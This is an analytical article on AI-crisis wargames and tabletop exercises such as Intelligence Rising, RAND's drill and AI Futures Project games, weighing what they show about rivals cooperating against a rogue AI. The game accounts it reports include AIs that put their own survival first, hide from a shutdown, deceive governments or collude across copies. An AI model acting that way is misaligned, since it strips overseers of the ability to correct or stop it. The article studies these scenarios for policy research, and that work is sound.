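# Wargames and tabletop exercises on how rival labs and states respond to a rogue AI

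## What these exercises are and how they work

In wargames and tabletop exercises about rogue AI, people play governments, AI companies and sometimes the AI itself, and decide what to do as a simulated crisis unfolds. Researchers, think tanks and officials have run them since 2017. The exercises explore whether rival companies and states would act together in time if an AI system escaped its developers' control. There are very few real cases to study, so organisers watch how players respond to a simulated one.

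A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based simulation in which people take roles and decide how to respond to an unfolding scenario. A wargame simulates a conflict or competition, and its players' decisions change what happens next. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) bases its definition on those decisions but acknowledges that the field has no single accepted definition, and many people use "wargame" loosely to include tabletop exercises. The difference still matters somewhat, because officials who discuss a fixed script can reveal what they would want to do, but they never face the consequences of a bad choice. A run is one playing of an exercise with one group of players.

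### Rogue AI and loss of control

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the wishes of its developers and users and that they cannot readily stop. Loss of control means that no person or organisation can reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. A model that a hostile government has stolen and is using is not rogue under these definitions, because the government controls it. A rogue AI does not have to be a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some scenarios feature only capable software agents that spread from machine to machine.

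Published definitions of loss of control differ on this and other points. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that some require an AI more intelligent than people, while others require only a sufficiently capable one. In the International AI Safety Report, loss of control means there is no clear way to regain it, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows for recovery. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees instead. A "deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as harm can be, up to human extinction. An exercise about a joint response more or less has to assume the bounded degree, because rivals would have little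 reason to meet over a deviation and nobody would be left to respond after extinction.

Exercises also tend to mix situations that put different pressures on the players. In a race, rivals compete to build AI that may prove dangerous, but nobody has lost control of any AI yet. The rivals can agree to hold back, for instance by capping compute, the hardware and processing time needed to train and run AI systems. Each side fears that the other will get ahead, so each has a motive to defect, which means breaking an agreement or secretly continuing what it agreed to stop.

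An ambiguous incident begins with damage of unknown cause, such as failed power grids or lost hospital records, and the players must try to establish who or what caused it, a task called attribution. A rival state is an obvious suspect, but the players may also need its help if the culprit turns out to be an AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that loss of control would most likely emerge gradually. If so, a real case might stay ambiguous for a long time.

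Once all the players accept that an AI has escaped, they have a common opponent, and it becomes natural to propose a coalition, meaning two or more rivals taking joint action against the rogue AI. Players still have some motives to cheat. A government might want to conceal how far the AI has got into its own networks, or keep a captured copy to study. But these motives differ from those in a race, so anyone who applies a race game's result to an escaped AI also needs to argue that people who break their word for a lead would break it when facing a shared danger.

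*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise by the American research organisation RAND that includes both an ambiguous incident and a known rogue AI. In the first turn, participants playing senior US officials face a huge cyberattack that their government is struggling to attribute. In the second, set about a week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents are behind it.

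### A turn, from briefing to debrief

Most exercises proceed in turns. The facilitator, who runs the exercise, opens with a briefing on the date, the state of the technology and what has just gone wrong. Teams discuss this in private, negotiate with one another and commit to actions. Someone, often the facilitator, then decides what those actions lead to, a step called adjudication. The facilitator announces the new state of the world, and the next turn starts from there.

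A climate exercise from 1995 shows how a session can run. Parson (1996), in *A Global Climate-Change Policy Exercise*, divided 25 participants into teams for the European Union, Russia, China and the United States, and built each of two days around one future international meeting. In the morning the teams met separately and wrote proposals of a page or two. They exchanged these over lunch, and afterwards a member of each team defended its proposals before the whole group. In the afternoon the teams could bargain or stay apart. By evening each team had to write a statement of what the parties had agreed, if anything, and a candid instruction to its own officials on how to carry it out. The instruction is useful for studying defection because it records what a team intends to do about a promise as well as the promise itself.

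AI exercises follow much the same order. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes role-plays that alternate negotiation with separate phases for private and public actions. That work led to Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) sets out its rules. Each turn, every team commits to its actions without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator resolves them all together, so no team can wait to see whether a rival has kept a bargain. Each team gets only two policy actions a turn, so it can deal with only a few issues, and it may keep those actions secret.

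The length of a turn limits what an exercise can show about delay. In the free-form games that Avin and colleagues ran, each turn stood for one or two years, so a month of hesitation before a shutdown would not show up. RAND's two turns are about a week apart. It also matters whom the players represent. RAND's ten to sixteen players all belong to one government, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who chairs their meeting. The players can decide to approach Beijing, but no team plays the Chinese government and can accept or refuse.

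After the last turn, Avin and colleagues hold a debrief. They reveal whatever was secret, ask players how well their roles achieved their goals, and invite objections to the way the facilitator resolved their actions. A good exercise is vivid, and people come away more confident in its lessons than one afternoon can justify. The debrief gives them a chance to point out that the crisis depended on a doubtful ruling.

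### Who decides what happens

Adjudication is how a wargame settles what an action achieves, such as whether two rival governments stop a rogue AI by cutting the power to every data centre in which it is running. The UK Ministry of Defence sorts methods of adjudication by how much room they leave for judgement. Under free adjudication, the adjudicators rely on their own experience, and might rule that the AI had already copied itself abroad. Under rigid adjudication, they apply rules and data fixed in advance. For example, a table could give the number of surviving copies, or the shutdown could have a one-in-three chance of working, so that the players must roll a five or a six. Semi-rigid adjudication starts from the rules, but a person can overrule the result. Players and adjudicators can also decide by collective opinion. A matrix game has a set procedure for this kind of discussion: a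 player gives several specific reasons why an action should work, the others argue against it, and a ruling follows directly.

Under free judgement, the facilitator can respond to any plan the players come up with, which is useful when nobody knows what the options are. But outcomes then depend on one person's beliefs. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes in their early games depended heavily on the facilitator's view of the world. Some organisers use a separate group of adjudicators, called a "white cell", partly so that players do not suspect the facilitator of steering the game.

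Fixed rules make runs easier to compare, but they cover only what the designer foresaw and still reflect the designer's beliefs. In a later version of their game, Avin and colleagues had players roll one die for each unit of research talent they assigned to a project. If success required at least one six (an invented threshold), one unit of talent would succeed about 17 per cent of the time and four units about 52 per cent. The rule thus builds in the assumption that more researchers bring faster progress. Dice do have the advantage of allowing for bad luck. The Ministry of Defence warns that adjudicators who nudge results towards the average can hide how easily a plan fails by chance.

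Military umpires can consult records of past battles, but adjudicators in these exercises have hardly any evidence for estimating how an escaped AI would spread or how fast people could contain it. When an adjudicator tells players that their shutdown came too late, the ruling may reflect the adjudicator's own opinion about AI.

### What an exercise is for

Organisers may want to teach, to explore, to rehearse a plan or to test a hypothesis. In a teaching exercise the organiser knows the lesson beforehand, while in an exploratory one the organiser is looking for questions and options that nobody had listed. Organisers rehearse an existing plan to find where it fails. The Ministry of Defence's handbook gives an example from 1905, when Major General Grierson spent five months gaming a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had allowed seven days to ship the British army across the Channel,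 but in the game it took 34. Testing a hypothesis is more demanding because the organiser must vary one condition across many runs and hold the rest steady.

Elizabeth Bartels, a specialist in games for policy analysis, divided policy games into four types in 2020. The table uses Gruetzemacher and colleagues' summary of these types and adds an invented question about rogue AI to illustrate each one.

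| Type of game | Aim | A question that would suit it |
|---|---|---|
| System exploration | Draw out experts' own models of a problem and how it may develop | Which organisations would have to act before anyone could shut down an escaped AI? |
| Alternative conditions | Compare how people decide in different circumstances | Do players share evidence sooner if their governments have a hotline? |
| Innovation | Find options that break with present practice | What could rivals offer one another as proof that they have stopped? |
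| Evaluation | Judge players' actions against a standard | Did the team carry out its emergency plan correctly? |

Of Bartels's types, evaluation is the closest to rehearsal, and alternative conditions is the closest to hypothesis testing. None of them matches teaching, because they all collect information for policy. In practice, organisers mix these purposes. Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching game, but its facilitators also use it to explore. This is risky because a facilitator who wants players to feel the hazards of a race may let the race go badly, and the bad ending is then poor evidence that races end badly.

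Parson (1996), in *How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?*, rules out prediction and hypothesis testing for this whole family of methods, because each run is a tiny sample of a very complicated event and much of what happens in it would not happen again. Bartels's category of alternative conditions looks more promising, but it requires many runs under each condition, and RAND's report on its rogue-AI scenario covers only four runs, all with the same scenario. Parson does expect the exercises to produce ideas. He retells a story from the strategist Thomas Schelling about a game of a Soviet invasion of northern Iran, in which a military planner realised that Tehran held ten times more usable jet fuel than anyone had thought, because households there cooked with kerosene. Anyone could check that afterwards without the game, whereas a finding that the Chinese team refused to share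 its logs is much harder to check.

Avin and colleagues report conditions under which role-play suits a problem, taken from Parson's chapter *What Can You Learn from a Game?* The stakes should be high enough to justify the expense, and the problem too complex for standard analysis. The outcome must depend on the interacting decisions of several parties, their choices must be ambiguous or poorly known, and large numbers of complex organisations may have to work together. The forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong adds that one should expect large changes and conflict between the decision-makers. An escaped AI fits these conditions rather well. But a good fit mostly means that the alternatives are weak, and Parson himself remarks that the weakness of other methods would equally support consulting oracles and fortune-tellers.

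### How the method reached AI research

Modern wargaming began in Prussia in the 1820s, when an officer, von Reiswitz, and his son wrote rules for simulating battlefield manoeuvres. In 1824 they showed the game to the chief of the general staff, who recommended it to the whole army, and other countries soon copied it. By the 1960s Cold War strategists were wargaming nuclear catastrophes, while Herman Kahn at RAND pioneered scenario analysis. Businesses and emergency planners adopted related methods. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, these methods were extended to AI in July 2017, when Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk tried an unstructured role-play about AI strategy, which later became Intelligence Rising.

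The evidence comes from several sources. Facilitators have kept records of repeated race games, and in some exercises a person plays the AI. RAND has convened mock crisis meetings of US officials, and governments hold their own drills. In July 2026, AI agents carried out a real attack that can be compared with the scenarios. Researchers have also had language models play such games and have built mathematical models of the same choices. Forecasting researchers have tested how often role-players make the same choices as the real decision-makers.

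## Repeated games of the race to advanced AI

Intelligence Rising, the game that grew out of the 2017 role-play, puts players in charge of governments and technology companies that are racing to build advanced AI. Its facilitators ran it 43 times between September 2020 and July 2024, for a total of almost 200 hours. Gruetzemacher and colleagues published what they learned in the journal *Futures* in February 2025. Having so many runs can help distinguish recurring events from those that happened once by luck, but the results need careful interpretation because the facilitators documented fewer than half of the runs and the game's rules produce some of the results.

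### From free-form role-play to a game with rules

*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) traces the game to a comparison of methods for studying the future of AI, which identified scenario role-play as an important one. For the first two years the game had hardly any rules. Avin and colleagues held more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants, who chose their own roles and could attempt anything. To keep play realistic but not too cautious, the organisers suggested that about one action in ten should be something the player thought had only a 10 per cent chance of happening in reality. In one run, three players acted as presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. It ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 per cent, a basic income that kept most people content, and press reports that somebody had built an AI with general, human-like abilities.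 Sources in the story disagreed about whether it was safe, with confidence ranging from 25 to 75 per cent.

Free-form play produced many stories like this one, but Avin and colleagues found it hard to see patterns across them. In September 2019 they and several collaborators rebuilt the game at a workshop in Oxford. Two teams now played the governments of the United States and China, and two played technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In the first version each team had two players, either a president and a defence minister or a chief executive and the head of an AI laboratory. The designers revised the rules in February 2020 and moved the game online when the pandemic began. All 43 runs in the study used the online rules, although some groups from 2022 onwards played in the same room with laptops and phones.

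Each turn represents two years. Each team takes two policy actions, which it describes in its own words, such as a treaty, a blockade or a recruitment drive. It also divides its research capacity among AI projects and can keep that research secret too.

Research follows a technology tree, a chart showing which advances each new one requires. The 2019 tree had so many branches that some players chose at random. The online version has two lanes, one for AI that handles language and models the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The fourth and highest level is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Players can build it as a single goal-driven agent or as a broad collection of AI services.

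Each team has a budget and a score for each of three kinds of power: soft (influence), hard (military) and cyber. The facilitator uses these to judge whether an action works. Another score, for global stability, starts at 7 out of 10 and nearly always falls, for instance to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, as teams attack one another and neglect the harms that come with new AI products. Each team has its own conditions for victory, and under some conditions everybody loses. A team that reaches radically transformative AI must roll dice to learn whether its system is safe.

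### Who played, and what the facilitators wrote down

Five of the runs, with 20 to 60 participants each, took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can and often worry about AI. The other 38 were arranged by existing groups, usually with 8 to 12 people. Seven of these were for university courses, seven for think tanks or charities, six for training courses, six for student groups, four for AI companies, three for academic groups and two for insurance companies. The remaining three are listed as "other", and there is no separate category for government officials. Twenty-one runs took place in the United Kingdom, seven in the United States and eight entirely online. The only run in Asia was in Singapore.

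These players knew more about AI than most people. In at least 10 runs, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance, and in 15 others, more than half were training to do so. That background helps with the technical side of the game, but less with predicting what a Chinese minister would do.

After each run, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form describing what happened and ranking how strongly each of eleven themes, such as agreements, military threats and espionage, had featured. The facilitators did this for 17 of the 43 runs. They also wrote reports for clients after about a quarter of the runs. For the study, Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated any runs, gave each of the three facilitators their own forms to reread. Each then listed answers to three broad questions about lessons, recurring storylines and changes of mind. Together, they put the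 answers on virtual sticky notes and sorted them into groups.

The findings are therefore what three people remember and agree on. The study mostly gives frequencies in words such as "usually" and "in quite a few games", so readers can't calculate what share of treaties held. Claims that something never happened are probably more reliable than claims that something was common, because a facilitator would be likely to remember a single exception.

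### Blocs along national lines

The facilitators introduced the Chinese government and the Chinese company as separate teams, but the players generally sat at the same table and planned their turns together. The American government team spent the early turns trying to persuade the American companies to join a common strategy. The companies wanted something in return, such as friendly regulation, and they went behind their government's back much more often than the Chinese companies did. Later in a run, China often nationalised its company, while the United States tended to form a public-private partnership in which the companies kept the final decision about releasing the AI.

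If real rivals divided in the same way, a joint response to a rogue AI would need a bargain between two governments, and the American government might struggle to make its own companies comply. But some of this pattern comes from the rules. When the US team tried to nationalise a company, facilitators could require an extra check to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. The players, mostly Americans and Europeans, were also acting out their own idea of China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that they were more comfortable in Western roles, and doubt that confident portrayals are accurate. The players portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, but a portrayal by Western AI specialists is weak evidence of how China would act.

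### Secret research and last-minute deals

In most runs, teams used underhand methods in private while criticising others for the same conduct in public. In one example, Microsoft signs a treaty promising not to advance the most powerful AI until all the safety research is complete, but secretly carries on. Theft of algorithms or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) was also among the most common events. Surprisingly often, one bloc led in research while the other led in cyber power, so the leader in research could lose its advantage on the last turn.

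Only a few runs produced an agreement to slow down or jointly develop radically transformative AI. When one did, the facilitator could run a defection check. The facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply or try to cheat, and indicated how easy cheating would be, given the effort the parties had put into verification. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated.

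When several parties sign a treaty, at least one may well cheat even if each usually complies. If four parties each had an independent 20 per cent chance of cheating, for example, at least one would cheat in about 59 per cent of treaties (1 − 0.8⁴). That is still a problem for a treaty that a single secret project can ruin, but even if most treaties have a defector, it does not follow that players generally break their word. A facilitator who asks every team whether it wants to cheat may also give some players the idea.

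Races often led to negotiations near the end, particularly when players portrayed the two countries' leaders realistically. Under time pressure, the teams usually failed to find terms that both states could accept. When they did draft a hasty agreement, one of them often defected, and the game closed with cyberattacks or military conflict. The end of the game may encourage this, because without a later turn nobody can punish a cheat and a good reputation is worth nothing. Real governments normally expect to keep dealing with one another, but a government might not if it thought the first radically transformative AI would settle everything. In that case, the game's abrupt ending would be more realistic than it seems.

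Agreements worked better when players began early. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the best chances come from building trust over years and then adding a treaty with rigorous verification. Some players also did well by pausing before they reached the highest level of the technology tree, though the facilitators think this may be less realistic.

No team with radically transformative AI within reach delayed deploying it because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost all the runs. Many of these players knew the arguments about AI risk well, and teams playing companies had often spent the run lecturing governments about safety. Competitive pressure may have overcome their judgement. They may also have been playing the reckless executives they imagined, since the game's briefing slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, ask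 players to embody the character they are given. After four or five hours, some players probably also just want to see how the game ends.

American elections broke agreements too. Every two turns the facilitator rolls dice, adjusted for circumstances such as unemployment, to decide who wins the presidency. A change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually led the US team to abandon earlier commitments. In *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), by the news outlet Axios, Gruetzemacher says that conditions in the real race are also "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States". A treaty could plausibly fail this way even if everyone signed it in good faith. But the game has regular elections in the US and no scheduled political change in China, and the facilitators admit that even American players were not good at switching from one party's president to the other's.

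### Attacks by the side that is behind

In quite a few runs, the bloc that was losing the race attacked the leader. In a typical case, China and Tencent learn from published research or spying that Alphabet is close to radically transformative AI, and they launch a joint cyber operation to halt the project or, failing that, steal the technology. Some losing sides moved troops, and in a few runs players used nuclear weapons.

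Gruetzemacher and colleagues attribute the attacks to fear. A losing state may see a rival's success as a threat to its existence unless a treaty already protects its independence. Better safety research does not remove that fear. The facilitators frequently saw strong safety efforts fail because the trailing state started a conflict to stop its adversary's values from becoming permanent. As a result, they have become more worried about war and more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race if an agreement guarantees the autonomy of Western states. They acknowledge that it is unclear what would make the winner honour such a guarantee once it had the more powerful AI.

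The facilitators report that military conflict never improved the outcome of a run. It destroyed data centres, cost lives and research, and gave everyone a reason to release their systems quickly. In about a third of the most recent runs, the Chinese team invaded Taiwan to take its chip factories. This set American companies back a long way, but such disruptions tended to slow AI progress without stopping it. The facilitators also noticed that players found a build-up of cyber power more destabilising than one of armies, possibly because a team can do it in secret.

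A rogue AI would be hard to recognize in this setting. A team hit by a large cyberattack late in the race has good reason to blame its rival, because rivals often attack at that point. If an escaped AI were the true cause, the players would have to set aside a suspicion they had learned over the previous few hours of play.

### The safety check as arithmetic

Often more than one team develops radically transformative AI on the final turn. Each of these teams rolls separately for safety, and if any system is unsafe, the run ends badly for everyone. If the rolls are independent and each system has the same chance *p* of being safe, the chance of a good ending with *k* teams is *pᵏ*. The values of *p* in this table are illustrative, not the game's own odds.

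| Teams that build it | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.8 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.66 |

The game's rule makes coordination valuable from the start, because the world gets a good ending only if every team's system is safe. Three separate teams whose systems each have an 80 per cent chance of being safe give the world a 51 per cent chance of a good ending. If they merge into one project with the same 80 per cent chance of safety, the world's chance rises to 80 per cent without any better safety research. Even a joint project with a 60 per cent chance would be better than the three separate ones. To reach 80 per cent without merging, each team would need a chance of about 93 per cent.

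It also makes safety work less rewarding for a team acting alone. If a single builder raises its chance of a safe outcome from 0.8 to 0.9, the world's chance rises by the full 0.1. If two other teams are also building at 0.8, the same effort raises the world's chance by only 0.064, from 0.512 to 0.576. The team does all the extra work, but its rivals' risks reduce the benefit. Much as one would expect under such a rule, companies in the runs neglected safety until the very end or tried to get governments to pay for it.

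Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that good futures almost always require coordination between competitors. This partly follows from a rule they wrote into the game. The conclusion may well hold in the real world, since three companies building dangerous systems would create three opportunities for disaster. But that argument doesn't depend on the game, and the 43 runs add little to it.

This result depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that the teams' failures are independent, but companies that use similar methods, or that have stolen one another's models, may share the same flaws. If all three systems were certain to succeed or fail together, the chance of a good ending would be 80 per cent whether the teams merged or not. The second assumption is that one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending. If a single safe system were instead always enough to contain the unsafe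 ones, the chance of a good ending with three teams would be 1 − 0.2³, or about 99 per cent, and more competitors would make the world safer. Neither extreme is likely. The actual chance depends on how well people, perhaps with the help of safe AI systems, can stop an unsafe one that is already running. A game about responding to a rogue AI ought to explore this question, but in Intelligence Rising it is decided by dice.

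### What happens after an AI escapes

Intelligence Rising usually ends where a rogue-AI exercise would begin. The teams roll dice to determine whether the AI is safe, and the game ends after the facilitator describes the outcome. The US and Chinese teams don't have to compare evidence, shut down data centres or decide whether to believe each other. When their negotiations fail, the dispute is over who may build the most advanced AI and on what terms. Those failures are fairly weak evidence of whether the same players would cooperate against an AI that was already attacking both of them.

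The most relevant observation comes from the first structured version of the game. Avin and colleagues found that players agreed on AI safety more easily when they recognised a common threat, such as a dangerous technology nearing completion or a major accident that had just occurred. Players could then sometimes excuse earlier spying, sabotage and poaching of staff. This gives some reason to hope that rivals would form a coalition, but it rests on a small number of early runs, and Avin and colleagues give no counts. Agreement was also easier for the players than it would be for real governments, because everyone at the table believes a facilitator who announces an accident.

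In the later runs, governments that took strong action on AI safety early in a run sometimes turned to other goals a few turns later. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect that real governments could become complacent in the same way, and that perhaps only a "warning shot" (a serious but survivable accident) would regain their attention. They did not design the runs to test this.

### Facilitators who also designed and reported the game

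The three facilitators, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, helped design the game, judged the players' actions and wrote the study with Saeri. Their own beliefs about AI could shape the result at each stage. A facilitator who expects races to end in war may find a military threat more believable than a peace offer, give it better odds, and remember it better.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say most of this themselves. They write that the facilitators push the story in particular directions, both openly and without meaning to, and that the three facilitators are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. The facilitators also regularly swapped experiences, so their recollections are not independent evidence. The paper discloses a financial interest: facilitators received a fixed fee for runs with paying clients, although roughly half of the runs were unpaid and they often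 waived the fee for the others. A fixed fee gives them little reason to prefer one finding to another. The game's stated purpose of raising awareness of catastrophic risk probably influences them more.

They answer the charge of bias mainly by pointing to their procedure. Saeri led the discussions, each facilitator wrote down answers alone before seeing the others', and they had the old forms to jog their memories. This stops one person's favourite theory from taking over, but it cannot correct a belief that all three share, and the forms came from the same people who had judged the runs. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also ask other teams to design and run their own games so that everyone can compare results, which would be a better test.

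The designers' assumptions can at least be separated from the players' choices. The designers deliberately made companies race ahead of governments that fail to plan, so the finding that governments react too slowly partly reflects their own premise. They also made AI progress faster than their median forecasts to jolt players, and later found that real progress had come surprisingly close to the faster version. No rule required the Chinese teams to share a table, made a signatory cheat or prevented a team from delaying its AI. Those findings deserve more weight, although we still rely on the facilitators to report them.

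### Newer versions and players' own accounts

The game has continued to change. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" of measures for governing advanced AI, and the study leaves out the runs that used it. *Intelligence Rising*, a page by CSER, the Cambridge research centre where Avin works, lists five versions, including an educational board game and a free-form role-play for training AI researchers and senior decision-makers. By March 2025, according to Axios, the company teams could be OpenAI or DeepSeek. This partly fixes a weakness that Gruetzemacher and colleagues had acknowledged, which was that their game concentrated on giant firms while younger companies were producing many of the best systems. Gruetzemacher told Axios that he would like to run the game with members of the Trump administration. Serving officials would be a useful addition, since the players on record are largely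 students, researchers and people from think tanks.

The 2026 documentary *Intelligence Rising* shows political figures and thinkers from the European Union, China and the United States in a wargame about AI crises. It shares the game's name but should not count as a 44th run under the same rules. In a review of the film, Rubashevska (2026) objects that the players always knew they were being filmed and that the cast was overwhelmingly Western and male. An official on camera has an extra reason to sound responsible, and may be less willing to propose a secret programme than a student in a seminar room.

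Little evidence is available from players themselves to check the facilitators' accounts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players often left with more humility about planning and a stronger sense that AI could transform society, but warn that these are only the facilitators' impressions. They mention a separate study under way, using surveys and interviews. One player's post on an effective altruism forum, *agi development role playing game*, calls the game very entertaining and describes a home-made variant with four groups and five rounds of three years each. Each group in that variant starts with goals it must hide from the others.

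## Exercises in which a person plays the AI

In Intelligence Rising, dice determine whether the most advanced AI is safe, and play stops soon afterwards. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, runs an exercise that can continue past that point because one player plays the AI. That player can help the others, deceive them, hide, or set them against one another, and the others must respond without knowing the AI's goals. This makes the exercise a more direct test of whether rivals would act together against an AI already working against them.

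### Half-hour rounds from April 2027

The scenario begins in April 2027. An American company has just built an AI that programs better than any person, and China has stolen its weights and is running a copy. The designers start there because it is the last point in their forecast that feels to them at all like a robust prediction. They doubt that governments would do much before then, or that any company's security would keep China out. After that, governments might consider extreme measures, and the players decide which ones.

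According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, 8 to 14 people play its exercise for four hours, and past players include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. They take roles such as the US president, China, the head of a leading AI company and the AI safety community. Each round lasts about 30 minutes and represents a few months. The AI improves at the pace of the project's forecast unless the players slow it down.

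The AI player starts by rolling dice to determine the AI's values. The designers leave this to chance because they believe nobody yet knows how to make an AI reliably adopt the values its developers intend. The AI may end up with human values, other values, or a mixture, so a president who trusts it may be right in one run and badly wrong in the next.

Most runs end with the creation of superintelligence, which is unsurprising because the project's forecast puts it close to the starting date. Governments sometimes do so little that power passes to the leading company. Cyberattacks happen in every run, China invades Taiwan in some, and a few escalate to a third world war. The project does not report how many runs reach each ending.

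### A forecast built partly on games

Earlier runs informed the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a detailed story published in 2025 about a race between a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival. The writers worked forward one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The project also says that "more than a dozen" games, with hundreds of participants, informed the story, and that there have been over 30 runs in total, which presumably includes games played since the story came out.

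The games were most useful for the later part of the story. In autumn 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to stop using it while China is only two months behind. From that point the writers had to guess the strategy of an AI more capable than the best humans, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. In a game, somebody has to say what the AI does next and the person playing China has to react to it, whereas the writers could otherwise have just written that the AI finds a way to win.

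Games played since then can do little to confirm the forecast. They start from its account of April 2027 and follow its timetable, so a run that ends like the story may only show that the players accepted its premises. The timetable has also moved. In a podcast interview recorded in July 2026, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, project leader Daniel Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median date for the full automation of AI research. Slower progress between that milestone and superintelligence would give the players more rounds to negotiate, which could change the outcome more than any clever move.

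### An AI that wants to survive

We know what happens during these games mainly from players who chose to write about them. Some take part under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it or who was there. One player would not disclose their own role. Three players' accounts cover four games in total. These accounts are anecdotal, and outsiders cannot ask the other players whether they remember the games the same way.

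The AI researcher Steven Adler described playing the AI in *Clear-Eyed AI* (June 2025). A dozen people took part, including players in the roles of president and chief of staff and one man who represented the entire AI safety community. Dice determined that Adler's AI was not malicious but would choose its own survival over doing right by humanity if the two conflicted.

An AI with those values might cooperate as long as nobody threatened it. If the American and Chinese governments began to plan a joint shutdown, they would give it a reason to fight them, so they would have to hide their negotiations from a system that both countries were using for research and perhaps for security. That would be hard even for allies, and these two governments would have spent the previous months hacking each other.

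The humans may also have to deal with more than one AI, because the exercise opens with China running a stolen copy of the American one. The two AIs may well start with similar values, so they might find it easier to agree than their governments do. If they cooperated, each could tell its own government, for example, that the other side was about to attack or that a shutdown was unnecessary. They would already be working together while the humans were still slowly forming a coalition.

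Similar AIs would not always be allies, however. In another game, the AI player portrayed copies with different system prompts (the standing instructions that an operator gives a model) as frequently coming into conflict. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a related scenario in which three American companies are only a month apart in AI development. Competing AIs might expose each other, which would help the humans, or each might offer to help a government against the other. Much would probably depend on whether the AIs could make each other credible promises.

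### A joint shutdown that came too late

The machine-learning researcher David Krueger took part in a game in Washington based on AI 2027, with well-known AI thinkers and current or former senior officials. The AI went rogue conspicuously, which gave the players as clear a warning as they could have hoped for. They agreed to shut AI down internationally and unplugged the servers, but doing this properly took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, most of the players thought it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone and find a way to expand, by hacking, manipulating people or using some method they had not thought of.

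This is an encouraging sign that rivals may be willing to act together, and cheating did not break up the coalition. But the conditions were favourable, because nobody had to work out whether an AI or a foreign government was responsible, and many players already took the danger seriously. Krueger does not explain how the states reached agreement or what they gave up. Unplugging every server would stop a great deal of ordinary business, but a player can agree to it just by saying so.

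The delay is harder to interpret, because it may come from the length of the rounds. If each round represented a few months, as is usual, a shutdown that the players ordered in one round and completed in the next would take months, however willing they were. With one-day rounds, they might have cut the power within a week, or they might have argued for a month about who should go first.

The players also decided for themselves at the end that they had lost, without playing out the AI's recovery. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo's team estimates that about 99 per cent of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare to one another. An AI confined to a few other machines would therefore have very little computing power for research or for running copies of itself. It might still win by waiting until people switched the data centres back on, or by persuading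 someone to help. The players' verdict depends on how much a superintelligence could do with a handful of computers, which nobody knows.

### A pause led by the United States, and one that only China wanted

One player took part in two games that differed in which government was worried about AI. In the first, the US president was much more alarmed and competent than the player expects a real one to be, and led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The humans won easily. In the second, which the organisers called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the alarmed and competent one, and regarded both human extinction and American dominance through AI as unacceptable. The American government, the companies and the other human players behaved roughly as people expect them to. There was no pause, and the AIs won easily.

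The player explains the difference by what each side could expect if talks failed. Without a deal, the United States would probably win the race and China would probably lose it, and both would face some risk that AI would take over. So when the United States proposed a pause, China was happy with almost any terms that gave it a share of the future. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil were too afraid of opposing Washington to support it. When China was the one that wanted a pause, it had little to offer the United States, which was ahead in the race and did not share its fear.

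As an invented example, suppose the United States expects 90 per cent of the long-run benefits of AI if it wins the race and AI does not take over, and nothing if AI does. If *q* is its estimate of the chance of a takeover without a deal, racing is worth 0.9 × (1 − *q*) to the United States. If a deal would remove the risk completely, the United States gains from signing as long as it keeps more than that share of the benefits.

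| American estimate of takeover risk (*q*) | Value to the US of racing | Largest share it would give China |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85.5% | 14.5% |
| 20% | 72% | 28% |
| 50% | 45% | 55% |

If China loses the race and AI does not take over, it expects only the other 10 per cent. If it puts the risk of an AI takeover at 50 per cent, its expected share from racing is 5 per cent, so it should accept almost any deal. But in the second game China would not accept American dominance. If China therefore needs a 40 per cent share, it could get a deal from an American government that puts the risk at 50 per cent, but not from one that puts it at 5 per cent.

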